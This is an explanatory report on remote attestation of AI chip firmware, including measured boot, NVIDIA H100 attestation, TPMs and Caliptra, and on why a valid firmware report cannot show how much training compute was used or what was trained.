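# Remote attestation of chip firmware and the verification of AI training runs

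## What rules on AI training need to know, and what a chip can report

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a computing device signs a record of the software it loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check what it booted. It is an ordinary computer security technique. Google, for example, uses security features on its chips to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised its data centre machines, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

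Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has tried to use remote attestation to check compliance with rules on AI training. Governments have begun to set rules on how companies develop their most powerful AI models, and may one day agree on such rules with each other. Someone then has to check compliance, and the evidence is inside chips owned by the party being checked. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which software a chip started with, and it might also help verify what the owner did with the chip. How much it can help depends on what happens in a training run and on which facts about the run would have to be checked under the rules.

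### How thousands of chips train one model

A modern AI model is a neural network: a very long list of numbers, the weights, plus a fixed recipe that combines them with an input to produce an output. In a language model the input is a stretch of text and the output is a guess at the next word. Training is the search for weights that guess well. The developer starts from random weights, runs a batch of data through the network (a few thousand passages of text, say), measures how wrong the guesses were, and works out for each weight how fast the error would grow if that weight went up. That list of slopes is the gradient. Every weight then moves a little way downhill:

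new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

This is the simplest form of a gradient step. Training repeats it thousands or millions of times, each with the next batch of data. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses and training does not adjust. Other hyperparameters include the number of layers in the network, the number of passes over the data, and the share of steps that use reinforcement learning, which scores what the model does instead of training it to copy examples.

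*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large training runs at the time as using hundreds or thousands of specialised AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPUs, joined by fast links and working together for weeks or months. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory. A model with 175 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 350 gigabytes, and an H100 typically has 80. Engineers therefore split the weights into shards and place one on each chip. Each shard contains millions or billions of numbers that change after every gradient step, so at any moment a chip holds only the current values of its own shard.

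The size of a run is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the total depends on the design of the network, the number of weights, the amount of data, how often the developer reuses that data, and the training algorithm. Shavit credits an H100 with 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 a day. At that rate GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which took roughly 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs, would need about 3,640 chip-days, or ten H100s running for a year. A projected model with ten trillion weights would take 1.3 × 10^28 FLOPs, or some 412,000 H100s running for a year. Shavit assumes for simplicity that every chip works at full speed all the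 time, so real runs would need more chips or more time.

Runs of this size are hard to hide altogether because they require large buildings, a lot of power and large shipments of chips, but their purpose is much easier to hide. Shavit points out that a run for a socially useful model and a run for a criminal one use the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data. An inspector could not tell them apart by looking at the racks.

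### Firmware, hashes and signatures

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Because it runs before anything the user loads, it is a natural place to put a monitoring function and a natural target for a cheat. An outsider who wants to rely on firmware has to know exactly which version the chip is running, and two standard cryptographic tools make that possible.

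The first tool is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) ran the whole Book of Genesis in the King James Version, 39,808 words, through the widely used function SHA-256 and got 64 characters, starting with 675d7731. The same input always yields the same string, and the calculation is quick. Nobody can practically work back from the string to the text, or find two texts that share a string. Even a tiny edit, such as changing one letter of Genesis, produces a string that bears no resemblance to the original one.

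These properties let an inspector who has examined a piece of code record its hash and later compare it with a new hash of the code on the machine. If the two match, the code is the same, and if they differ, the code has changed. The hash does not reveal the owner's code. Mittelsteadt concedes that some officially backed hash functions have turned out to be flawed, but he rates a successful forgery against the best ones as immensely improbable. A more basic limit is that matching hashes show only that two files are the same, not what the code does, so the inspector must have read the code beforehand or trust someone who has.

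To make a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute a short string from the message. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can check that the string belongs to that message and could only have come from the holder of the secret key. A chip with its own secret key can therefore sign a hash of its firmware, and someone far away can check that the report is genuine and that the firmware is the expected version. This is remote attestation, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines as a "root of trust", such as a secret key in isolated memory, signing a measurement of the system for a remote party.

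### The prover and the verifier

Shavit calls the two sides the prover and the verifier, and most later work has kept these names. The prover develops the AI system, runs the chips and wants to show that it has followed the rules, and the verifier checks whether it has. The verifier may ask the prover to keep records or hand over certain information, for example. The design problem is to find the smallest set of such demands that would expose a violation with high probability.

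Shavit considers two relationships. In one, a government oversees companies on its own territory, where it can already impose fines and criminal penalties and require firms to keep records, as it does for financial transactions. In the other, states check each other, or an international body checks them. He cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

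Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains why the second relationship needs strong verification. When verification is weak, states that cheat are less likely to face a response, and each state has more reason to cheat first because it expects the others to cheat. A treaty can collapse this way even if every party would have preferred to keep it.

Shavit makes the strong assumption that the prover is a "covert adversary", which may break a rule for gain, but only if it can still appear compliant. A system built for such a prover needs a high enough chance of detecting cheating, but does not have to make cheating impossible. Refusing to cooperate with the checks counts as a sign of guilt, as it would in a financial audit. The nuclear record shows that covert adversaries exist. Baker recounts that inspections for nuclear materials at first concentrated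 on sites that states had declared, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon despite the inspections.

The assumption leaves out a party that no longer cares whether it appears to comply. If a state leaves an agreement and openly trains whatever it likes, the verifier already knows that the state isn't complying, and no report from a chip will stop the training. Aarne, Fist and Withers treat this as a separate case. They distinguish minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and expect the security a chip needs to depend on the setting. They use "adversary" as engineers do, for anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company evading a regulation.

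Even an honest prover's weights, data and hyperparameters are trade secrets or state secrets, and a verifier that collected them would be a target for spies. Shavit therefore requires that the system not expose them, cost little, need few changes to existing hardware, and hold up against government hacking groups. These requirements conflict, because the facts a verifier most wants to establish are largely the prover's most closely guarded secrets.

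### The facts that training rules turn on

Shavit lists four properties of a run that a verifier might want to establish:

- **Total training compute**, the number of operations the whole run used. It is a rough indicator of what a model can do.
- **Properties of the training data**, for example whether the text given to a language model contains code for exploiting security holes.
- **Properties of the hyperparameters**, for example the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning.
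- **Performance on benchmarks**, standard tests that bring out what the finished model can do, including what it can do after a little further training on a particular task.

A rule can also combine several facts about a training run. Shavit gives the example of a rule that a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code, with more than X FLOPs, may not score above Y on benchmark Z. Baker gives two similar examples. In the first, training must stop once a model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. In the second, large models for autonomous weapons must go through specified measures during training, such as practice on inputs designed to fool them. Facts like these could support a simple duty to report large runs, a ban or licence for the riskiest ones, or an obligation to add safety training before anyone uses the model.

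The four facts are not equally good guides to danger. Compute is the simplest to state as a number, but Sastry and colleagues call it only a high-level proxy for capability, and one that needs regular revision as algorithms improve. Benchmark scores are closer to what a regulator cares about, but the verifier has to be sure that the tested model is the one the run produced, and not a less capable model that the prover has substituted. Where to set any of the thresholds is also an open question. Shavit admits that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's capabilities from the size of its training run.

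France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, describes attestation as a mechanism for verifying the integrity and state of a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data from the machine's owner. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that the chip records what software runs, and that the user can get this information from the chip without relying on whoever operates it. Attestation thus establishes code identity, meaning which code the chip loaded, as identified by its hash. Shavit's four properties, by contrast, are workload claims, which describe the computation itself, such as how many operations it took, which weights it produced, and which data went in.

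### Who proposed what, 2020 to January 2024

The earliest proposals came from researchers. In April 2020, Brundage and 58 colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks asked industry and academia to develop security features for AI chips, and asked AI laboratories to account in detail for the compute used in a single project. In February 2021, Mittelsteadt, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed hashing the code of military systems such as drones so that inspectors could detect later changes. His proposal did not cover training runs.

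Governments began to take the subject seriously in the autumn of 2022. On 7 October the United States barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, making those chips an instrument of foreign policy. At the end of November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. An essay in Asterisk magazine describes the calls for oversight that followed from policymakers and the heads of the leading laboratories. Hardware looked like the practical place to begin, because data, algorithms and trained models can be copied at almost no cost, whereas the best AI chips are physical objects that fewer than two dozen factories can make.

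Shavit saw export controls as another reason to verify how chips are used. A government that cannot tell harmful training runs from beneficial ones has little choice but to withhold chips from everyone in a country, and verification might allow it to lift the restriction. In March 2023 he proposed that chips occasionally log copies of the weights in their memory, which the prover would then have to explain with records of the training run. In April 2023 Baker compared this kind of hardware-based checking with the history of nuclear inspections and concluded that, with substantial preparation, its foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those arms control had already managed.

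In October 2023 the United States tightened its chip controls, and the Department of Commerce asked for public comment on building governance mechanisms into chips. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about what 3,200 H100s could perform in a year at Shavit's rate. The order relied on companies' own reports and left open how to verify them. In January 2024 a CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-end AI chip, together with trusted execution environments that would let users prove how much computation or which dataset a run had used. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but official interest continued. In June 2025 the UN scientific advisory board's *Verification of Frontier AI* named computing power as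 one of the most promising areas for checking what frontier developers do.

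## How remote attestation proves which firmware a chip booted

Shavit's scheme and the CNAS report both depend on a chip accurately reporting its own firmware. A program can output whatever its author likes, so doctored firmware can report the hash of the unmodified version instead of its own. Remote attestation avoids this problem by having code that runs earlier hash the firmware before it starts and store the hash where the firmware cannot alter it.

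### Measuring each stage before it runs

A chip starts up in stages. The processor first runs a small piece of code in read-only memory (ROM), which the factory fixed in the silicon and nobody can update. This code does little except load and start the next, larger piece of firmware. That piece loads another, and so on until the chip is ready for the user's work.

In a measured boot, each stage measures the next one by hashing it before handing over control. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation, gives the example of a device whose ROM measures a bootloader, which then measures an operating system kernel. The kernel could then measure an application. Nothing measures the ROM itself, so there is no evidence about it, and an outsider has to rely on the device's maker to vouch for it. *RFC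 9334* notes that such components are usually called "roots of trust".

The measurements also need a safe place to stay. If they sat in ordinary memory, a malicious bootloader could wait until it was running and then overwrite the entry about itself. One common solution is a special register that software can add to but never write directly. It starts at zero when the chip restarts, and the only operation the hardware offers is called "extend":

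new register = H(old register || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two strings end to end. Each extension includes the old value in the new hash, so the final value depends on every measurement since the restart and on their order.

### A worked example with three stages

Suppose a toy chip runs three pieces of code after its ROM: a loader, a power manager and a scheduler. Each is four digits long, and each digit stands for a byte. The loader is 2951, the power manager is 1947 and the scheduler is 7828. The toy hash function divides a number by 97 and returns the remainder as two digits.

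The measurements are then 41 for the loader, 07 for the power manager and 68 for the scheduler. The register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 41 gives 0041, which leaves 41. Joining 41 and 07 gives 4107, which leaves 33, and joining 33 and 68 gives 3368, which leaves 70. An inspector who knows the three genuine files can repeat this calculation and expect 70.

If someone changes one digit of the power manager, from 1947 to 5947, its measurement becomes 30 and the register ends at 42. If the code is unchanged but the chip loads the scheduler before the power manager, the register ends at 95. The order matters because code that runs early can change the conditions under which later code runs, for instance by switching off a protection.

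| Boot | Measurements, in order | Register after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 41, 07, 68 | 41, 33, 70 |
| One digit of the power manager changed | 41, 30, 68 | 41, 56, 42 |
| Scheduler loaded before power manager | 41, 68, 07 | 41, 94, 95 |

The altered power manager measures the scheduler, so it can extend the register with any number. It can't remove its own measurement, which the loader recorded before the power manager ran, but it could try to steer the register back to the honest value. With the toy function this is easy. After the register reaches 42, the chip can record an invented fourth stage with measurement 41, and since 4241 leaves a remainder of 70, the register returns to the honest value. With SHA-256, the attacker would have to find a string that leads to one particular value out of 2^256, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

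If the register value is wrong, the verifier cannot tell from it alone which stage was wrong, so these systems usually also keep a log of the individual measurements in ordinary memory. The verifier replays the log through the extend rule and checks that the result matches the register's value. If someone has tampered with the log, the two will not match.

### Secure boot, measured boot and rollback

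Measured boot does not stop any firmware from running. If the toy chip has only measured boot, it runs the altered power manager and ends with 42 in its register, and nobody may ever check that value.

With secure boot, by contrast, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on each stage before starting it and stops the boot if the signature is missing or wrong. The toy chip would therefore never run the altered power manager. To check signatures, the chip holds the manufacturer's public key, or a hash of it, in ROM or in fuses, which are tiny one-time switches in the silicon. But secure boot alone gives a remote outsider no evidence of whether it is switched on or which of the manufacturer's many signed versions the chip started.

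Attestation signs the record that measured boot produced and sends it to someone else. A chip can have secure boot, measured boot or attestation without the others, although attestation with no measurements to report would be of little use. The combination matters for checking compliance with a rule, because secure boot limits the firmware to what the manufacturer has signed, and attestation shows an outsider which signed version the chip booted.

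Secure boot still accepts faulty firmware after a fix is released, because the manufacturer's signature on it stays valid. Suppose version 4 has a bug that lets the owner switch off a monitoring function, and version 5 fixes it. The owner can bring the bug back by reinstalling version 4. Anti-rollback protection prevents this. Each release carries a security version number, and the chip stores the lowest number it will accept, often by burning fuses that it cannot restore. Once the chip has recorded 5 as the minimum, it rejects version 4 despite its valid signature.

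This protection works only after the minimum has gone up. If the owner never installs version 5, the chip still accepts version 4. Attestation covers that case because the report shows that the chip is running version 4, and the outsider can reject it. Raising the minimum is also hard to undo. If version 5 has a serious fault, nobody can go back to version 4, so manufacturers have a reason to raise the minimum sparingly.

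### The challenge and the signed report

*RFC 9334* assigns roles to the parties in an attestation. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to let a laptop onto a company network. The manufacturer usually acts as both the endorser, which vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably, and the reference value provider, which supplies the known-good measurements.

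These roles do not correspond exactly to Shavit's prover and verifier. The attester is the chip, while the prover is the company that owns the chip and may want it to report falsely. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this, noting that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to modify the attesting component or extract its keys. Shavit's verifier, a regulator or a foreign state, is a relying party in *RFC 9334*'s terms. It can also do the technical appraisal itself or trust another organisation's result.

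The verifier begins by sending the chip a challenge containing a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip includes the nonce in its report before signing. Without this step, a prover could save a report from a boot with approved firmware in January, install different firmware in February, and send the January report whenever anyone asked. If the right nonce comes back under a valid signature, the chip signed the report after the challenge was sent.

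The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but it doesn't show when the device took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have produced the values at boot, long before anyone asked for them, and that its state may change immediately after it signs. A chip that has been running for six weeks can correctly return hashes from six weeks ago.

The RFC describes two other ways to establish freshness. One is a signed timestamp, but many trusted execution environments lack a trustworthy clock. The other is an "epoch ID", a value that a central distributor periodically sends to everyone. A verifier using nonces has to track each one it issues, whereas a single epoch ID can serve many devices at once, which would matter to an inspector responsible for a hundred thousand chips.

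The verifier next checks the signature, using a public key for the chip that it got from a source it trusts. It could keep a list of every chip's public key, but more often the manufacturer issues certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given thing. One certificate identifies the owner of the key that signed the report, another identifies the owner of the key that signed that certificate, and so on up to a root certificate, which the manufacturer signs with its own root key. If the verifier has a trustworthy copy of the root certificate, it can check every other certificate in the chain. It then compares the measurements in the report with the reference values.

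*RFC 9334* describes two ways for the verifier's result to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the verifier appraises the device's evidence once, and the device then shows the result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the device gives its raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model hides the chip's details from the relying party, which would suit a prover that wants to keep them secret, but the relying party then has to trust that the verifier appraised the evidence properly.

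### What an NVIDIA H100 reports

The H100 reached the market in late 2022. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* calls it the first AI accelerator with comprehensive features for confidential computing, which means processing data inside a trusted execution environment. The software to use those features arrived only in July 2023, with version 12.2 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, four months after Shavit published his proposal. NVIDIA built attestation into the H100 for cloud customers, who want to confirm that a chip is genuine and unmodified before sending it private data. Checking an AI developer's compliance would use the same mechanism, but the chip's owner would be proving something to an outsider.

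NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this works inside the chip. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026), a security analysis. They ran H100s in a server, added monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted the functions that fetch attestation reports and certificates, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They acknowledge that some of their account is inference. For example, NVIDIA said in a talk that one of the GPU's security processors produces the attestation, but its patents name another. The researchers could not determine which is correct from outside the chip, but they say it makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

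An NVIDIA engineer described the GPU's boot order in a post on the company's developer forum. Some boards carry a separate security controller, Microchip's CEC1736. On those boards, both the CEC1736 and the GPU's own boot ROM check the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, a small controller inside the GPU. The driver on the host computer then sends the GPU the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature on the first part of that firmware, which then loads and checks the rest. The GPU System Processor then starts SEC2, a processor designed for confidential computing.

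This is secure boot at every step, so all the firmware must carry a valid signature from an authority the chip recognises, which for these components is NVIDIA. A regulator that wanted H100s to run firmware with a monitoring function would therefore need NVIDIA to sign it, and probably to write it.

In the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, into each GPU's fuses. The GPU signs its reports with a second key pair, the Attestation Key. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPU creates this pair during boot, deriving it partly from measurements of its early firmware, and then signs the new public key with the Device Identity Key. Different early firmware should thus produce a different Attestation Key.

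The chain from that key back to NVIDIA has five certificates:

- the Attestation Certificate, for the key that signs the report
- the Device Identity Certificate, for the individual GPU
- the Provisioner Certificate, for the NVIDIA authority that signs device certificates
- the Model Certificate
- the Root Certificate, which NVIDIA signs for itself

According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU supplies the Attestation and Device Identity Certificates and the driver supplies the others. Since the driver runs on a machine that an attacker might control, the verifier discards the Root Certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

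An H100 attestation report contains 64 records. Each record has a measurement type, a size and a cryptographic hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and the VBIOS, which is the firmware in the GPU's flash memory. The GPU signs the report with its Attestation Key. Because the hashes are listed separately, rather than combined in one register as on the toy chip, an inspector can see which record has a mismatch.

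NVIDIA says the measurements cover fixed hardware settings, the firmware and VBIOS, the state of the hardware after initialisation, certain runtime states, the microcode that the driver loads, and some signed proprietary data. Outsiders cannot easily be more specific, because the published reference files give the records generic names such as "Measurement_1" without identifying the component each one describes.

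NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds each driver and VBIOS release, signs them, and hosts them on a public service in a format called Reference Integrity Manifest. An IETF wiki page gives a short web request that returns the list of manifests, which covers network cards and switches as well as GPUs. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, fetches the matching manifests, checks NVIDIA's signature on them, and compares each GPU measurement with the allowed values in the manifests.

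The output is a set of yes-or-no answers and a few identifying details, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists. The answers include whether the nonce matched, whether the signature was valid, whether any certificate had expired, whether the measurements agreed with the reference values, and whether secure boot and the debug facilities are on. The debug setting matters because debug access is designed to let engineers inspect and change a running chip. The identifying details include the hardware model and the driver and VBIOS versions. None of the claims describe the calculations the chip performed.

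### How to read a pass or a failure

The "driver" measurements in NVIDIA's manifests do not directly cover the kernel driver, the program on the host computer that controls the GPU. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes loading a modified version of the kernel driver and finding that attestation still passed. A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The report was therefore accurate even though the driver had been modified. The driver runs on the CPU, so the CPU's own attestation has to cover it.

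A chip can also fail attestation for harmless reasons. NVIDIA repairs some H100s by burning fuses that permanently switch off a faulty memory channel. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the new values. An NVIDIA advisory told customers that the resulting failure came from a deliberate hardware change and was not a security breach. Under an arms control agreement, the same error would look like an accusation of cheating, so the parties would need a procedure for resolving innocent mismatches before anyone treated one as a violation.

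Attestation is also hard to do without NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes two ways to appraise a report. The customer can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result, or run a verifier locally. Intel offers an alternative service with a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. An inspectorate that ran its own verifier could do the comparison itself but would still need NVIDIA to supply the reference values. According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA also collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity from users of its service. A state checking chips in secret facilities would probably object to that and want an offline copy of the manifests.

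### Blackwell and Rubin

In May, Red Hat (2026) listed NVIDIA's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and their successors, the Blackwell chips, as supporting confidential computing, with the Rubin generation to follow. The scheme is broadly the same in the newer chips, with some internal changes. Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor from Blackwell onwards, whereas the Foundation Security Processor did this on the H100. They interpret this as NVIDIA moving early security functions into SEC2.

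With Rubin, the unit that users want to check becomes the rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of GPUs, CPUs and switches that work as one machine, and NVIDIA describes it as the first trusted execution environment to span a whole rack. *RFC 9334* calls this arrangement a "composite device" and gives the example of a network router with several slots. Each slot produces evidence about itself, and a lead attester collects the evidence and sends it to the verifier with a description of how the parts fit together.

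The description of the layout is hard to make trustworthy. In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, describe binding separate components into one trusted system, to prevent relay and substitution attacks, as an open challenge. In a relay attack, a machine that could not pass the check forwards the challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere and passes back its answer. Because every signature is valid, the verifier wrongly accepts the answer as coming from the first machine.

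### The Trusted Platform Module and Caliptra

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the older and more familiar example. It is a security chip, or an equivalent function inside another chip, found in most modern business computers and many servers. It contains a bank of registers that follow the extend rule from the toy example, and it can sign their contents together with a nonce. However, Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM does not collect measurements itself and relies on another component to supply them. It can therefore protect the record of a boot, but the quality of that record depends on the code that made it.

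A TPM normally holds measurements of the host computer, not of the AI chips plugged into it. Its register values can also vary between machines in equally good condition. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* provides reference values for the company's own systems, but only for registers that stay the same across machines and configurations. An inspector would have to check the remaining registers another way, for example by reading the log of individual measurements.

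Caliptra is a design for a root of trust that a chipmaker can build into its own processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it, and it is open source, so outsiders can read both the circuit design and the firmware. Caliptra has its own small processor and ROM, separate from the chip's main processors. The ROM checks the signatures and security version number of Caliptra's firmware, then measures that firmware before starting it. Caliptra can also store measurements of the chip's other firmware, and it signs them when a verifier requests them.

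Caliptra's keys work much like the H100's Attestation Key, but with more layers. The chip starts from a device secret in the fuses and combines it with the measurement of each firmware stage to derive that stage's keys. Each layer certifies the next, and the manufacturer certifies the first. If someone alters a stage, the chip derives different keys from that stage onwards, so the altered stage cannot produce the original's signatures.

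Open designs address one of Gu and colleagues' complaints about NVIDIA, that its documentation leaves the functions of several security processors largely unexplained. A suspicious government's engineers could read every line of an open design such as Caliptra, but they could not tell from the code whether the factory built that exact design into a given chip or kept copies of the secrets it put in the fuses.

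### What a valid report proves

Suppose a verifier sends an H100 a fresh challenge and every check passes. It is then entitled to believe this sentence:

*After the verifier sent its challenge, a genuine NVIDIA H100 signed a report in which the measured firmware and settings match the values NVIDIA published for driver version D and VBIOS version V.*

Even this limited proof assumes that the hash and signature methods are sound and that the chip's secret key has never leaked, whether through the factory, a software flaw or someone opening the package. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign any report on an ordinary computer. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised the manufacturing process that installs the keys could forge evidence.

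The ROM and the measuring code also have to work as designed. If a bug lets altered firmware run without being measured correctly, the chip will produce an authentic report with false measurements. The measurements describe code as it was loaded, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in unaltered firmware may leave its recorded hash unchanged. The verifier therefore also needs some confidence that the firmware itself is secure.

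The genuine H100 that answers a challenge may not be the one the verifier has in mind. The Device Identity Certificate identifies an individual GPU, so a verifier with a register of declared chips can check that the answer came from a chip on the list. *RFC 9334* similarly cautions companies that proving a laptop came from the right manufacturer does not prove that the company owns it. But the certificate does not establish where the chip is, so a prover could relay the challenge to a compliant chip in another building.

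Most of all, the verifier has to trust NVIDIA, which makes the chip, certifies its key, signs its firmware and publishes the values that count as correct. This matters little to a cloud customer who has already chosen NVIDIA's hardware. But a government checking a rival's data centre may be unwilling to accept an American company as the authority on all of these points, particularly if the data centre is American. *RFC 9334* allows a verifier to record the keys of particular devices directly, after its own security analysis, and so depend less on the manufacturer's certificates, though it would still rely on the same ROM and factory.

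## Why knowing the firmware does not reveal the computation

If the verifier trusts NVIDIA and every signature, certificate and hash from an H100 checks out, the verifier knows which firmware the chip booted. But the attestation report would be the same whatever the chip computed afterwards, and that computation is what rules on AI training concern.

### Two clusters with identical reports

Two hypothetical clusters each have 10,000 H100s with the same driver and VBIOS versions, under a rule that bans unlicensed training runs above 10^25 FLOPs. Cluster A trains a permitted model with 10^24 FLOPs, and cluster B trains a prohibited one with 10^26. Shavit gives an H100's speed as 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, cluster A needs 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and cluster B needs about 116 days. Both operators restart their machines on 1 March and begin training immediately.

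That afternoon the verifier sends a fresh challenge to one chip in each cluster. It does so again on 1 May. By then cluster B is just over halfway through its run, while cluster A has long since finished its own and is simulating weather. On both dates the two chips return the same firmware hashes, settings and version numbers. Their responses differ only in the nonce, the signature and the certificates that identify each GPU.

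The firmware measurements cannot depend on the customer's work, because NVIDIA fixes the reference values for each release before any customer has run anything on it. If the measurements varied with that work, they would not match the reference values, and honest customers would fail the check.

### What is missing from a boot report

The most obvious omission from an attestation report is the user's training program. An H100's measurements end with the firmware and microcode that the driver loads. The program arrives later, as compiled code from the host computer, and the report contains no hash of it. Similarly, the toy chip's register stays at 70 whether its scheduler runs a payroll program or a neural network. Shavit notes that AI chips also do other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and that there is no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a network.

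Knowing the program would still not reveal its inputs. The same training script can produce a small model or a huge one, depending on a settings file, and can train it on novels or on code for breaking into computers.

The report also omits the run's outputs, so it can't link a model submitted for benchmark tests to the run. Even a verifier that knows exactly which weights a machine is using doesn't know where they came from. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) discusses attestation for a language model that assesses grant applications. Attestation can show that the approved model ran, but it doesn't remove any bias the model picked up from its training data.

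A boot report also does not record how long the chip worked. A verifier that sends a challenge every hour learns only that the chip was switched on each time, because an idle chip responds just as well as a busy one. The verifier can calculate an upper limit on the computation. For example, 10,000 H100s at full speed perform at most 8.64 × 10^23 operations a day, so a cluster of that size that is only 100 days old cannot have completed a training run of 10^26 operations. But this calculation requires the number of chips and their arrival dates, which the firmware does not provide.

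Finally, each report covers one chip, while a training run spans thousands. Suppose somebody counted the operations on every chip in cluster B and got 10^22 per chip. The operator could claim that it had trained a hundred permitted models of 10^24 FLOPs, one after another, which would give the same count. To apply the rule, the verifier has to know where one run ends and the next begins.

The operator can also make it harder to tell which chips belong to a run, for instance by having several companies each contribute a few. Shavit raises this possibility for governments that can compel firms to take part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of "gluing" attacks, in which a prover presents segments of different training runs as consecutive parts of one.

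Methods that check the computation directly may not identify the chip that performed it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes systems that validate remote GPU work by recomputing random parts of it, which tests whether the answer is correct but not which physical chip produced it. A verifier of training rules needs to check the computation, identify the chip, and confirm that the chip performed the computation.

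### Proving that nothing else ran

All of this concerns a run that the prover has admitted to. Enforcing a ban also requires showing that no prohibited run took place. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes this problem for a single GPU, where the operator declares what the chip is running and a verifier that does not trust the operator must check that the chip is running nothing else, such as hidden training. Shavit proposes to show that no forbidden run took place partly by proving which other runs the chips did.

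To show that no run happened, the verifier has to account for nearly all of the prover's capacity, whereas one good piece of evidence can show that a run did happen. Cluster B's run takes about 1.16 million chip-days at full speed. A company with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year, so the run would use 3.2 per cent of them. Even if records accounted for 96 per cent of the company's chip time, the remaining 4 per cent would be enough to hide the run.

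Some of the unexplained capacity may be in chips that never answer a challenge because the verifier doesn't know they exist. Shavit wrote in 2023 that vendors had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to find them. He also expected to exempt some chips, at least until someone finds a reliable way to recognise large-scale training. The guarantee therefore covers only the chips the prover lets the verifier monitor.

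Some of a chip's work may happen in sessions that nobody reported. If a chip passes attestation on 1 March and again on 1 June, its owner may have restarted it with different firmware in April and switched back in May. The June report describes only the latest boot. Shavit mentions a simple version of this trick, in which the prover puts off installing the required firmware until shortly before an inspection.

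In practice, the verifier may only be able to compare totals. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who notices that an organisation has more computing power than it reports using on a project, and asks about the rest. The difference does not prove that there is undisclosed work, since the remaining chips may be idle, but it gives the auditor something specific to investigate.

### What computer security tried between 2004 and 2016

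Security researchers described the general problem long before anyone proposed verifying AI training. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) argued in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that attestation certifies the wrong thing. Someone who asks whether a distant computer runs Outlook 5.1 really wants to know whether the mail program obeys a security policy, and with only a hash, they have to take the vendor's word for that. The hash also doesn't cover the program's state while running or the inputs it receives.

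They also pointed out that patches make lists of approved hashes unmanageable. Users install different subsets of patches, so twenty optional patches allow more than a million versions of one program. An inspector would have similar trouble with a developer that edits its training code every day.

Haldar's group proposed attesting a trusted virtual machine, a program that runs other programs written in a portable language such as Java. The remote party checks the virtual machine by its hash, as usual. The virtual machine then examines the programs it runs and signs what it finds. The remote party can also send its own checking code to the virtual machine.

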